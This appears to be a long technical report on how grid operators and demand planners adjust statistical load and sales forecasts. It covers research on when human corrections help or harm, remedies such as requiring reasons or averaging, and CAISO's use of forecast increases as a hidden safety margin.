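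An operator knows about a public appeal to save power before anyone else, because it decides whether to make one. Estimating how much customers will respond is harder. PJM asked customers to limit their electricity use during Elliott, but no one could observe what the load would have been without the request. During Fern, ERCOT estimated that customers cut their use by almost 9,000 MW, even though it had made no appeal for conservation. If it had made one, much of that drop might have looked like the public's response. To estimate how large the next correction should be, an operator would need to compare similar customers who did and didn't receive an appeal, or collect results from many appeals.

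### Disconnected customers

After a hurricane, operators may know which parts of the network are disconnected while the model still forecasts normal demand there. Triebe and colleagues propose calculating the correction from forecasts for individual nodes, which are the substations and other points where the transmission network supplies local areas. An operator gives each affected node a factor between zero and one, and the system multiplies the node's forecast by that factor before adding up the forecasts for the region.

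For example, suppose three nodes have forecasts of 30, 20 and 10 MW for 18:00. If the first two are disconnected and the operator expects half the customers at the third to have power by then, the factors are 0, 0 and 0.5, and the regional forecast falls by 55 MW. To set these factors, the operator has to know the state of the network but doesn't have to estimate the load in megawatts.

Today, operators make such corrections by splitting a regional forecast according to each node's usual share. Triebe and colleagues compared this method with forecasting each node directly. They used data from one MISO utility with more than 100 nodes, whose average loads ranged from 0.16 to 37 MW. The average absolute error per node was 7.79 MW with the split forecast and 0.38 MW with direct forecasts.

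The benefit may be smaller than the gap suggests. The RMSE of the split forecasts was 7.88 MW, barely above their average absolute error. This suggests that each node's error was nearly the same size every hour. If so, the shares were mostly wrong by a constant amount, and updating them from recent load could remove much of the error without a new model.

These corrections must also end at the right time. As readings from the disconnected nodes come in, the model's forecast starts to fall, and an operator who keeps the factor at 0.5 may then count the outage twice. Triebe and colleagues suggest switching to corrections based on recent errors once readings are available. After power returns, the low readings remain in the model's inputs for up to 15 days, so the forecast may need an upward correction.

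### Why operators need explanations and ranges

An operator can't tell from a single forecast number whether the model already accounts for an event. Triebe and colleagues argue that to adjust a forecast with confidence, or to decide not to, operators need a simple model, a breakdown of what contributed to the forecast and a range of uncertainty for the situation. Their model is a sum of separate parts, so an operator can see how many megawatts each part contributes.

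One Friday in June, load was lower than expected, and the recent-load part of the model carried some of that drop into Saturday's forecast. If a factory had closed for Friday only, an operator would want to add that amount back. If the factory was staying closed, the operator should subtract only the part of the drop that wasn't already in Saturday's forecast. Without a breakdown of how each part of the model contributed to the forecast, the operator could easily make the wrong correction in either case.

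The uncertainty range is most useful for checking hunches. If a forecast of 20,000 MW looks 300 MW too low and the range is 1,000 MW either way, the difference is well within ordinary error and is a weak reason to change the forecast. But a confirmed 300 MW shutdown is worth subtracting however wide the range is, because it shifts the whole range down by 300 MW.

Because the model only adds its parts together, its breakdown is easy to read, but it can't represent heat having a different effect on weekends than on weekdays. Regional totals can also hide errors at individual nodes. On one Friday, the error for the whole utility fell around noon while the combined size of the node errors grew, because a large node's error had changed direction and offset the others.

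Triebe and colleagues tested how accurate the forecasts were. No operators corrected forecasts in the experiment, so there is still no direct evidence that explanations and ranges lead to better corrections, though the idea is plausible.

### A battery counted as load

An operator may be able to spot an error in the input data that the model can't detect. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026), a January presentation, describes how telemetry (the live readings that plants send to the control centre) corrupted a real-time demand forecast. An area's load wrongly included readings from a battery that took part in the market. The demand forecasts that day spanned about 10% of the day's highest load. CAISO doesn't name the area, and its real-time market covers much of the western US, so this may not have been California's own grid.

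The fault spreads because the real-time forecast follows measured load. Suppose the system wrongly adds a battery's charging to the load and subtracts its discharging. If the battery charges at 300 MW at noon, the measured load is 300 MW too high, and the next forecasts drift upwards. The usual error statistics may not reveal this, because the forecast and the measurement they compare are equally wrong.

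An operator who notices the fault can estimate its size from the battery's schedule or by calling the plant. Subtracting 300 MW at noon would then be a good correction. But if the battery discharges at 300 MW in the evening, the same fault makes the forecast 300 MW too low, and leaving the noon correction in place makes it 600 MW too low. The operator should remove the bad reading from the model's inputs as soon as possible and correct the forecast by hand only until then. CAISO doesn't mention any manual correction, so although one was needed, we can't tell from this case whether operators would have got it right.

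Faults like this recur. CAISO gives another recent example, in which the output of new plants wrongly lowers the measured load, and warns that lasting faults also distort its reserve requirements. In April, a later *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) outlined a procedure for identifying and classifying abnormal data used to set those requirements before discarding the data. A person may have to find the first fault of a given kind before software can check for others like it.

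### New facts with familiar effects

Most of these events differ in their details but affect load in ways that recur. The operator is the best source for the details of each new event, while past data usually give a better estimate of the size of its effect.

| Event | What the operator has to supply | What past data can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Public holiday | Usually nothing | The date and the effect on load |
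| Storm | Which schools and offices will close | The effect of closures and of extreme cold |
| Network outage | Which nodes are off and when they will return | Each node's normal load |
| Public appeal | When it starts and whom it covers | The usual response, after enough appeals |
| Large customer | A planned shutdown or start | Its usual consumption and response to prices |
| Faulty data | A kind of fault not seen before | Checks for known kinds |

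The node factors for a hurricane already divide the work this way. With a similar tool for storms, a forecaster could enter the school districts that have closed, and the tool would use past closures to calculate the reduction. PJM would first need to record closures in a consistent form, and it says it is looking for better ways to account for them.

Grid operators add recurring patterns to their models. After Elliott, PJM adjusted its short-term forecasting to capture extreme weather better. Utility Dive reported that grid operators' demand forecasts were more accurate during the severe cold of January 2025 than in the past, although that doesn't show which changes were responsible. In September 2026, after reviewing Fern and a second storm, Gianna, FERC still listed better load forecasting among the improvements needed.

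A recurring cause may still be too rare for a model to learn. Three storms with widespread school closures give only three independent observations. Until there are more, a forecaster can start from the average effect across the three and adjust it for known differences, such as a closure that covers only half as many schools.

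## How human judgement goes wrong, and what limits the harm

A forecaster who has information the model lacks has a good reason to change its forecast, but people also change forecasts without such information. PJM reports only its final load forecasts, so outsiders can't tell how much changes by its staff helped. Companies that forecast product sales have kept better records. Their software produces a base forecast for each product, a planner changes it or leaves it alone, and researchers later compare the base and final forecasts with actual sales.

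### Field studies of sales forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts collected from four companies. In three of them, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products, the planners' corrections lowered the error on average. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) put the improvement at 3.6 percentage points of mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).

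Upward corrections did much worse than downward ones. More than a third of the upward corrections went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 units and the company sells 580. If the planners had made only their downward corrections, the MAPE would have fallen by more than 20 points. Large corrections also did better than small ones, which made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a large change takes courage, so planners make one only when they have solid information about something like a sales promotion.

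At the fourth company, a retailer, upward corrections raised the MAPE from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the highest demand, so the MAPE was an unfair test of their work.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Corrections typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Raising the forecast was again more likely to do harm, and large cuts usually helped. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked.

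Both studies cover mostly conventional forecasting software. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines 30 million forecasts from a machine-learning system at a large European grocer, each for one product in one shop on one day in 2019. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy. According to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from the university where two of the researchers work, planners changed about 5% of the forecasts (roughly 1.5 million), and half of the changes helped. Planners often overcompensated for weather or discounts already included in the forecast. When they had information the system lacked, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of improving the forecast rose above 70%.

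Field records need careful reading because planners choose which forecasts to change. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a drug-sales forecasting system, warns that companies may give certain reviewers the difficult cases, which makes those reviewers look worse than they are. Comparing the base and final forecasts for the same product avoids that problem, but it can't show how well planners would have adjusted the forecasts they left alone.

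In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,888 products to three levels of human involvement. The products came from a consumer-goods company that supplies a large Chinese online retailer. For some products, the software forecast alone. For others, forecasters could change two intermediate steps, one of which set how much weight to give the retailer's own forecast. For the rest, they could intervene at all six steps, including the finished forecast.

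| Product and forecast | Average error, software alone | Two steps open to people | All six steps open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |

Full involvement halved the long-range error for established products and more than doubled the error for new ones. In forecasts made two weeks ahead for established products, limited involvement helped, but full involvement was no better than none. These figures come from one week in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, so they may not be typical.

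The strongest evidence for human involvement comes from another field experiment, which covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products at a chain that sells spare parts. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, reports that letting the merchants override the forecasts that feed the chain's inventory software raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. The paper also reports that better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean higher profit. A merchant who corrects only the products where mistakes are expensive could raise profit without improving average accuracy much.

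### Interpreting the success rates

If large corrections improve the forecast half the time, that is evidence that they reflect some real information, though not necessarily enough to lower the average error. Small corrections made at random would help about half the time, because a small correction in the right direction almost always improves the forecast. Large corrections made at random would help less often, because many would overshoot even when the direction was right.

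Wrong-direction corrections don't prove bias either. If a forecaster's corrections and the base forecast's errors both average zero, are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5, a third of the corrections will go in the wrong direction. With the right damping, the corrections as a whole would still lower the mean squared error by 25%.

Software makes the same kinds of mistake as people. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes an AI system that corrects a base forecast by comparing present conditions with similar earlier periods. On data from PJM, the system sometimes corrected in the wrong direction and sometimes spoiled a forecast that was already accurate. In both cases, similar earlier periods generally supported the correction. The system was more likely to correct in the wrong direction when conditions were only slightly unusual and the earlier errors had been less consistent.

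Percentage errors exaggerate the harm from upward corrections. If a company forecasts 100 units and sells 50, the error is 100% of sales. If it forecasts 50 and sells 100, the error is 50%, although both forecasts missed by 50 units. Some of the 20-point gain from dropping upward corrections may come from this asymmetry. But it can't explain why upward corrections went in the wrong direction more often than downward ones.

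### Why people change good forecasts

Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the poor record of upward corrections, since planners who estimate the effect of a promotion hear from enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They also tested whether planners had expected the effects of promotions sooner than they came, and found no evidence for it. *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?* (Legerstee and Franses, 2011) found a similar upward tilt at a large drug company. Managers in 21 countries raised 57% of their forecasts and lowered 43%, and the average change was +15%.

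Optimism can also build up as a forecast passes through an organisation. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence warn that several departments may adjust the same forecast for the same reason. In a power system, a forecaster might add 1,000 MW for a cold spell, and a control-room operator might then add another 1,000 MW for the same cold spell.

Planners also react to the last error. Fildes and Goodwin's talk about the pooled study, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (2024), lists a large error in the previous forecast among the things that prompt corrections. This reaction is reasonable only if the error is likely to persist. During Winter Storm Fern, PJM's peak forecast was 7.65% too high on Tuesday and 5.41% too high on Wednesday. Cutting Wednesday's forecast by 7% would have left it about 2% too low, a clear improvement. If Tuesday's error had come from a one-day factory closure,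 the same cut would have made an accurate forecast 7% too low.

People find patterns in random variation and then explain them. Fildes and Goodwin sat in on forecasting meetings where managers examined the latest movements in sales closely and often ignored older data. Some companies fitted their statistical methods to only the last six months of data. In an extreme example from December 2003, Bloomberg attributed a rise in US Treasury bond prices to the capture of Saddam Hussein, and half an hour later it attributed a fall to the same event.

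Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence, because the researcher knows which movements are random. In *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) asked business students to forecast monthly sales of an invented product. In months with no promotion and no rumours, students who were free to change the software's forecast did so 21% of the time, and almost 80% of those changes made the forecast worse. When the screen displayed rumours or managers' hunches, the students changed about half of the forecasts, and 70% of those changes made the forecast worse.

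Forecasters seem to make some corrections for reasons other than accuracy. The food company's planners changed 91% of their forecasts, often only slightly, and Fildes and Goodwin suspect that some wanted to show they were doing their job. A consultant told them, anecdotally, that managers tend to change more of the forecasts they discuss early in a meeting than of those they discuss later. At the drug company in their study, managers spent about 80 person-hours a month in review meetings. According to Goodwin and colleagues, only 51.3% of its forecasts improved, and half of those improvements were smaller than 0.37%.

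*Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, points out that changing a forecast also makes people feel that it is theirs. Fildes and Goodwin add that the effort of adjusting forecasts can create an illusion of control. A planner who works hard on a sales forecast may come to believe that random swings in demand are predictable, and so make more changes.

Distrust of the model is another cause. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularised the term in 2015 with experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster.

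McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, looked for a similar effect in companies. They ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a conventional model with an AI system. In both settings, people reacted more strongly to poor forecasts when those forecasts came from AI, but they made smaller changes as the forecasts improved, so they weren't simply rejecting the technology.

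The label "AI" had no effect of its own in the laboratory, but McKinley and colleagues found that the retailer's staff made larger changes to the AI system's forecasts than to the old model's. The retailer had changed both the label and the system, so the field result is harder to interpret. Larger corrections aren't necessarily worse, since poor forecasts may need them.

People may also trust a machine less than they would trust a person after the same run of good forecasts. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised expectations most when participants thought the forecaster was human. A grid operator that introduces a new machine-learning model should therefore expect its staff to overcorrect after early mistakes,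 even if the model is more accurate than the old one.

### Accepting a bad forecast

People can also trust a model too much. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applicants with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the weaker AI. They spent less time on each résumé and followed the AI's recommendations blindly, while the others stayed alert and improved with practice.

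Over-reliance depends on circumstances. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of decision aids in courts, cites research in which people's workload and thinking style affected how they responded to such aids. People do not always defer to these aids, however. The first field trial of risk-assessment software in criminal justice, with a sample of 1,891, found no detectable effect.

The students in Goodwin and colleagues' study also missed corrections they should have made. The software's forecast ignored promotions, but the screen showed the estimated effects of similar past promotions. Even so, students who were free to change the forecast left it unchanged in 24% of promotion months. When they changed it in those months, 83% of the changes helped.

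A forecaster who has watched a model do well for months may stop checking its inputs. Such a forecaster would miss faults like the one in CAISO's system, which wrongly counted a battery as load. If reviewers counted only harmful corrections, they would rate this forecaster highly, because they would overlook the bad forecasts left uncorrected.

### From product sales to electricity load

Forecasts of a large system's load leave much less error to remove than sales forecasts do, so a casual change that would hardly matter for a volatile product can easily spoil a good load forecast. PJM's average error in July 2026 was 1.6%, while the software in Revilla and colleagues' experiment was off by at least 50%. If PJM's errors are normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation is about 2%. Adding 3% without any useful information would then improve the forecast in only about 23% of hours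 and raise the RMSE from 2% to 3.6%. Adding 1% would improve it in about 40% of hours.

But smooth load also makes a real event easier to correct for. If ordinary forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2% and a storm unknown to the model will cut load by 10%, a forecaster who lowers the forecast by 10% will improve it more than 99% of the time, provided the storm arrives and has the expected effect. For a product whose sales regularly vary by half, the same adjustment would often make the forecast worse, even if the event did lower sales by 10%.

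The difference shrinks for smaller areas. Triebe and colleagues report that forecasts become steadily less accurate at finer scales, with a steep decline below 1 MW. An operator who watches more than 100 nodes has a job much more like a sales planner's, with many noisy series and little time for each. Some nodes will always appear to have a pattern. The number of forecasts may discourage changes, but it also makes it easier to overlook a forecast that needs correcting. It probably discouraged changes at the British retailer, where four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts a week and changed about 8% of them.

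Load forecasters get feedback within hours, whereas a sales planner may wait a month or more. Faster feedback should help them learn, but laboratory studies suggest that seeing outcomes alone is the least effective form of feedback. According to Legerstee and Franses' review of this research, forecasters struggle to separate random error from lasting faults in their own forecasts. A load forecaster who sees that yesterday's final forecast was 800 MW too low doesn't know whether the model or the correction caused the error.

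Published load forecasts also suggest that seeing the actual load every day isn't enough to eliminate errors. Möbius and colleagues found that Germany's forecasts were too low on average in every year from 2016 to 2019. Operators don't say how much of those forecasts came from hand corrections, so this finding isn't evidence that people caused the errors.

Load forecasters have different reasons from sales planners for leaning in one direction. They have no sales department hoping for higher demand, so the optimism that Fildes and Goodwin describe should matter less. But fear of a shortage can also push their forecasts up, and some operators deliberately raise the forecast as a safety margin. On a cold morning, these increases may look just like a sales planner's optimism. The sales studies found that downward corrections did better than upward ones, but this is therefore weak grounds for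 trusting cuts to a load forecast more than increases.

The grocery study is the closest match to load forecasting, because its base forecasts came from machine learning, covered single days and already included the weather. Its planners tended to count the weather twice, and a load forecaster who adds megawatts on a hot day risks making the same mistake. The planners had a high success rate when they used outside information, which for a load forecaster could be the knowledge that a factory will close. In the EDF comparison described earlier, the hand-adjusted forecast did better only around holidays, which is consistent with the grocery results but is weak evidence about the corrections themselves.

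Control-room operators also work under stress, with high stakes. Time pressure could lead them to accept a bad forecast or overreact to the most recent error. None of the sales studies measured how people perform in an emergency.

### Requiring a request and a reason

Requiring an extra step before people can change a forecast can prevent many needless corrections. In *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, Goodwin (2000) tested three changes to how people enter their forecasts. Accuracy improved when the statistical forecast stood unless the person explicitly asked to change it, and also when the person had to record a reason for the change. Asking people for the size of their adjustment instead of a new forecast was less successful.

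Goodwin and colleagues later reported that, in that experiment, requiring a reason made unnecessary changes significantly less frequent without discouraging useful ones. Even asking "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced unnecessary changes, so part of the benefit probably comes from making people stop and think.

Reasons are easy to invent, so recording them is most useful if someone later checks them against the results. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of the companies they surveyed said they recorded the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. A load forecaster who enters "cold weather" has recorded a reason without explaining why the model's own response to cold is too small. A better entry would name the information the model lacks, such as "steelworks closed from 17:00, confirmed by phone, 300 MW".

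### Limits on size and advice on the screen

Goodwin and colleagues tested whether banning small corrections, which did so badly in the field, would help. They had 130 students each make forecasts for 41 months. One group could change the forecasts freely. Another could make only changes above a minimum size, 31 units for series with little random variation and 51 for noisier ones. A third group received advice on the screen. If a student tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion, a message warned that this would probably reduce accuracy. If a student left a forecast alone in a promotion month, a message suggested considering a change.

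The table gives the average percentage errors, measured against the underlying demand before the researchers added random variation.

| Type of month | Months | Software alone | Free to change | Small changes banned | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25 | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| Rumours | 7 | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Promotion | 9 | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
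| All | 41 | 22.4% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% |

The ban made accuracy worse, because many students responded with bigger changes. In months with rumours, they enlarged two thirds of the changes the software had rejected, and 79% of the enlarged changes did harm. The ban also discouraged useful corrections. Students attempted a change in 65% of promotion months, compared with 76% in the group without restrictions.

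A minimum correction size would probably cause the same trouble in a control room. An operator who expects 200 MW of extra load, but can enter only 500 MW or more, must either ignore the information or exaggerate it. If the base forecast is 200 MW too low, a 500 MW correction leaves it 300 MW too high.

Advice worked no better on average, mainly because students ignored it. In ordinary months and months with rumours, they made more than 77% of the changes the software advised against, although they had to press a button to confirm each one. In promotion months, they followed the advice to make a change 48% of the time. They also rated the advice less acceptable than the ban. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people may resent a challenge to a decision they have already made, and that advice given beforehand might work better.

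Good advice would have helped if the students had followed it. The free group's changes lowered the error in promotion months by 7.5 percentage points, but they raised it in ordinary months, which were nearly three times as common, by enough to outweigh the gain. If those students had made only their promotion corrections, their overall error would have been about 20.8%, lower than both their actual 23.4% and the software's 22.4%.

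A second person can also decide whether to accept a correction, as when a colleague reviews the forecast in New England. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, tested this in experiments where a supervisor chose between an AI forecast and a planner's revision. Supervisors were too optimistic about the revisions even when they saw how often past revisions had helped. They used these figures more when the researchers broke them down by the direction and size of the revision, provided that the success rates differed clearly. A reviewer of load forecasts might learn more from separate records for large increases and small cuts than from a single average.

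### Showing forecasters their record

Legerstee and Franses studied what happened after a session in September 2007 at which the drug company showed its 21 managers how they had changed past forecasts and how accurate the results had been. The managers also learned more about how the statistical model worked. Earlier analysis had found that they gave the model too little weight, even though part of their bonus depended on accuracy.

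| Measure | Before the session | After the session |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts left unchanged | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Forecasts raised | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Average size of change, ignoring direction | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Manager's error minus model's error, in units sold | +10 | −70 |
| The same difference, as a share of sales | +1.8% | +0.2% |

With error measured in units sold, the managers' forecasts went from slightly less accurate than the model's to somewhat more accurate, but the evidence for this improvement is only moderately strong (p = 0.066). With error measured as a share of sales, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Managers who reduced the size of their changes most tended to gain the most accuracy. However, eight of the 21 managers still changed every forecast after the session, as they had before it.

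The study had no control group, and its later data cover only October to December 2007, so the improvement could partly reflect easier months. The company also gave all the information at once, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing past results from the effect of understanding the model better. Still, a grid operator that keeps both base and final forecasts could try this with little extra work. Its forecasters could then compare the two, which they can't do from the daily load figures alone.

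### Averaging the person and the model

Another remedy is to let people make their corrections and then average the corrected forecast with the base forecast, which is the same as applying half of the correction. Legerstee and Franses cite a 1990 paper by Blattberg and Hoch that has this rule in its title, "50% model + 50% manager". In the earlier example of four evenings, the full corrections raised the RMSE from 361 to 483 MW, while averaging would have lowered it to 232 MW. That is close to the 221 MW from the best damping factor, and averaging doesn't require estimating anything from the log.

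If the model's forecast and the hand-corrected one are averaged equally, the result's mean squared error is at most the average of theirs, so it is never worse than the poorer forecast. It can still be worse than the better one. If a forecaster correctly subtracts 300 MW for a confirmed factory shutdown, averaging puts 150 MW of the error back. It is therefore best to apply corrections for confirmed events in full and average only those that rest on general judgement.

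The pooled study by Fildes and colleagues also found that planners' corrected forecasts became more accurate when a statistical procedure removed bias from them. But the test used corrections people had already made, so they had no chance to react to the procedure. A forecaster who knows that the software will halve every correction can enter one twice as large. Many of the students did something similar when they enlarged their changes to get past the minimum size.

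## Raising the forecast for safety rather than accuracy

Operators sometimes raise a load forecast they believe is already right, because running short of power usually costs more than having some to spare, and a higher forecast gets more plants ready. Unlike a sales planner's mistaken optimism, this bias is deliberate, so a loss of accuracy doesn't by itself count against it. Raising the forecast makes sense if the extra capacity is worth its cost and changing the forecast is a good way to get it.

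### How large a margin should be

Suppose each megawatt of over-forecast costs 1 unit, mainly for starting and running plants that nobody needed, and each megawatt of under-forecast costs 4. If the load is as likely to be above the forecast as below it, adding one megawatt to the forecast saves 4 half the time and wastes 1 the other half, for an average gain of 1.5. The operator should add it and then consider the next one. As the forecast rises, the chance that load will exceed it falls. Once that chance is down to 20%, another megawatt saves 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average and wastes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so there is nothing more to gain.

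In general, the operator should stop at the figure f where

β × P(L > f) = α × P(L ≤ f), which gives P(L ≤ f) = β / (α + β).

The forecast with the lowest expected cost is therefore the β/(α + β) quantile of load. If α = 1 and β = 4, this is the 80th percentile, which load has a 20% chance of exceeding. If the two costs are equal, it is the median.

The table shows the result for a forecast that is right on average and has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW.

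| Cost of 1 MW short, relative to 1 MW spare | Best percentile | Margin added (MW) | RMSE with margin (MW) | Reduction in expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 4 | 80th | 842 | 1,307 | 30% |
| 9 | 90th | 1,282 | 1,626 | 56% |
| 39 | 97.5th | 1,960 | 2,200 | 85% |

With costs of 1 and 4, the best margin makes the forecast 842 MW too high on average and raises its RMSE by nearly a third, but cuts the expected cost of errors by 30%. At the same costs, a margin of 2,000 MW is too large and makes the expected cost slightly higher than it would be with no margin.

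The margin should also change with the uncertainty. If the errors were half as large, the best margin would be 421 MW instead of 842 MW. A rule that adds 5% to every forecast of 20,000 MW or more adds at least 1,000 MW, whether the weather is settled or a cold front is approaching. A model that forecasts percentiles can adapt the margin to the conditions. Otherwise the operator can estimate the percentile from past errors in similar conditions, but extreme percentiles are harder to estimate. With 100 independent evenings, the standard error of the margin is about 143 MW at the 80th percentile and 267 MW at the 97.5th, where the estimate depends on the two or three worst evenings.

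Unlike the constants α and β, real costs per megawatt vary with the size of the error. The first few hundred megawatts of a shortfall may cost only the fuel for a fast-starting plant, while the last few may mean disconnecting customers. It still makes sense to add megawatts as long as the next one saves more than it costs, but the resulting forecast is no longer a simple percentile.

By the same formula, choosing a percentile implies a cost ratio. The 70th percentile that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used for substations implies that a megawatt short costs 2.3 times as much as a megawatt spare. CAISO, California's grid operator, first planned to set its new day-ahead imbalance reserve at the 97.5th percentile of uncertainty, then settled on the 90th shortly before launch, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) by its independent monitor, the CAISO Department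 of Market Monitoring. The change lowered the implied cost ratio from 39 to 9.

The monitor had thought the 97.5th percentile unnecessarily high in many hours, if not most. It argued, among other things, that CAISO's method treats capacity bought a day ahead as the only defence against a shortfall, although operators can still act after the day-ahead market closes. Every later remedy lowers β in the formula. If a plant that starts in ten minutes can fill the gap, for example, a shortfall costs only what that plant charges.

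### The case against hiding it in the forecast

The formula gives the load to prepare for, but that figure doesn't have to replace the forecast, which is also used by people with different costs. On a mild, sunny spring day, someone checking whether the grid will have too much power needs a low percentile of load, and a forecast raised by 842 MW understates the surplus. If the operator keeps the central forecast, as AEMO does, and publishes the range around it, each user can choose a suitable percentile.

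A hidden margin can also interfere with the reserve. Suppose an operator adds 842 MW to the forecast in the table, and a colleague who doesn't know this adds enough reserve to cover the 90th percentile, another 1,282 MW. Together they have prepared for 2,124 MW more than the central forecast, which covers 98.3% of cases instead of 90%. If software instead sets the reserve from the past errors of the final forecast, those errors include the 842 MW margin. The software therefore cuts the upward reserve to 440 MW, which brings the total back to 1,282 MW. The operator's margin then only increases the downward reserve required.

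A separate reserve has a price, which can be used to estimate α. If a megawatt of reserve costs $5 for an hour, the 90th percentile is the right target when being a megawatt short costs $45. If a fast-starting plant could cover the gap for $20, the 80th percentile would be enough. An operator who raises the forecast instead sees no such price, and will be blamed more for a blackout than for a few idle plants, so they will probably choose too large a margin.

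Outsiders can also check a reserve against its stated target, but there is no such target for the 1,000 MW an operator adds to a forecast "to be safe". For example, CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring could report that one of the real-time reserves had covered the actual uncertainty less often than its target of 97.5%.

The hidden margin also has advantages. It is quick, works with the existing software, and can cover dangers that no reserve formula measures. CAISO calculates its day-ahead imbalance reserve from uncertainty about net load, but the monitor points out that operators also consider fire danger, the availability of imports and the possible loss of power plants. The monitor concludes that CAISO should find a better formula. Until it does, an operator worried about a wildfire near a transmission line has good reason to want more capacity than the formula provides.

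### California's evening adjustments

CAISO's real-time market runs in three stages. An hour-ahead run schedules imports and exports, a 15-minute run can start fast plants, and a 5-minute run sets plants' output. Control-room staff can change the load forecast used in each stage, which CAISO calls load conformance or imbalance conformance. According to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring, the average adjustment in 2025 for the hour ending at 19:00 was about +1,400 MW in the 15-minute market and +430 MW in the 5-minute market. For comparison, the year's highest load was 44,506 MW.

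Staff adjust the load forecast to make up for inaccuracies in the market's models and to create "additional unloaded ramping capacity", which means plants that are running below full output and can quickly produce more. They want this capacity most in the early evening, when solar output falls and net load rises steeply.

The 15-minute market run gets plants ready for an extra 1,400 MW, but the 5-minute run uses only 430 MW of that, leaving about 970 MW ready but unused. If the whole adjustment were a correction to the load forecast, staff would have little reason to remove more than two thirds of it minutes later. On this reading, about 970 MW served the second purpose, as a safety margin, and 430 MW corrected for model error. The split is rough because these are averages over very different days and the 15-minute run must use an older forecast.

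Most areas in the western real-time market make larger adjustments in the 5-minute market than in the 15-minute market, as one would expect from staff who fix discrepancies as they appear. The only exceptions are CAISO and the Bonneville Power Administration in the Pacific Northwest. The monitor calls CAISO an outlier in both the size and frequency of its 15-minute adjustments.

The large adjustments began in 2017. The evening average for 2025 was about 400 MW below the highest hourly averages of 2023 and 2024, but the highest morning average rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to 770 MW in 2025. Some adjustments were clearly made in response to specific problems. Most of the midday adjustments of 2,500 MW or more came on 14 and 15 March, when solar output was unusually low and plants deviated from their schedules. Most of the extreme evening adjustments came during a record-breaking heat wave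 in late May.

The adjustments contribute to higher prices in the 15-minute market than in the 5-minute market during these hours. Each market run sets a price for the load it has to meet, and a higher forecast brings in more expensive plants. Customers therefore pay for the safety margin through higher energy prices, but nobody can tell how much of the price is due to it.

The monitor also objects that the real-time software plans several intervals ahead, while CAISO pays only the first interval's prices. If the software calls on extra plants at 17:00 to have them ready at 19:00, the cost of getting ready shows up in a provisional price for 19:00 that nobody receives. By 19:00 the plants are already running, and the price no longer includes that cost. The monitor wants CAISO to buy reserve one to four hours ahead instead, so that prices rise gradually as spare capacity runs down.

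CAISO has had an explicit real-time reserve, the flexible ramping product, since 2016. It was meant to reduce the need for manual adjustments, but it covers only the next 15 minutes. In 2025, the 15-minute market's price for upward ramping capacity was above zero in only 0.4% of intervals, counting any area that had passed CAISO's test for sufficient resources. The software nearly always had enough capacity for the next 15 minutes, but operators were worried about the next few hours. An explicit reserve replaces a hidden margin only if it covers the period that operators are worried about.

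### Why metered load is an unfair test

Comparing the adjusted forecast with the metered load overstates the staff's error, because part of what they add is a safety margin they never expected the load to use. If staff add 1,400 MW to a forecast that was about right, the measured error will be about 1,400 MW, including that margin.

Even the part of an adjustment that isn't a safety margin often has nothing to do with load. CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2026), the rulebook for its markets, allows staff to consider errors in the load forecast, but also wind and solar plants that deviate from their forecasts, outages missing from the outage system, generator testing and changes to pumping schedules. Staff can therefore deal with a supply problem by entering it as extra load.

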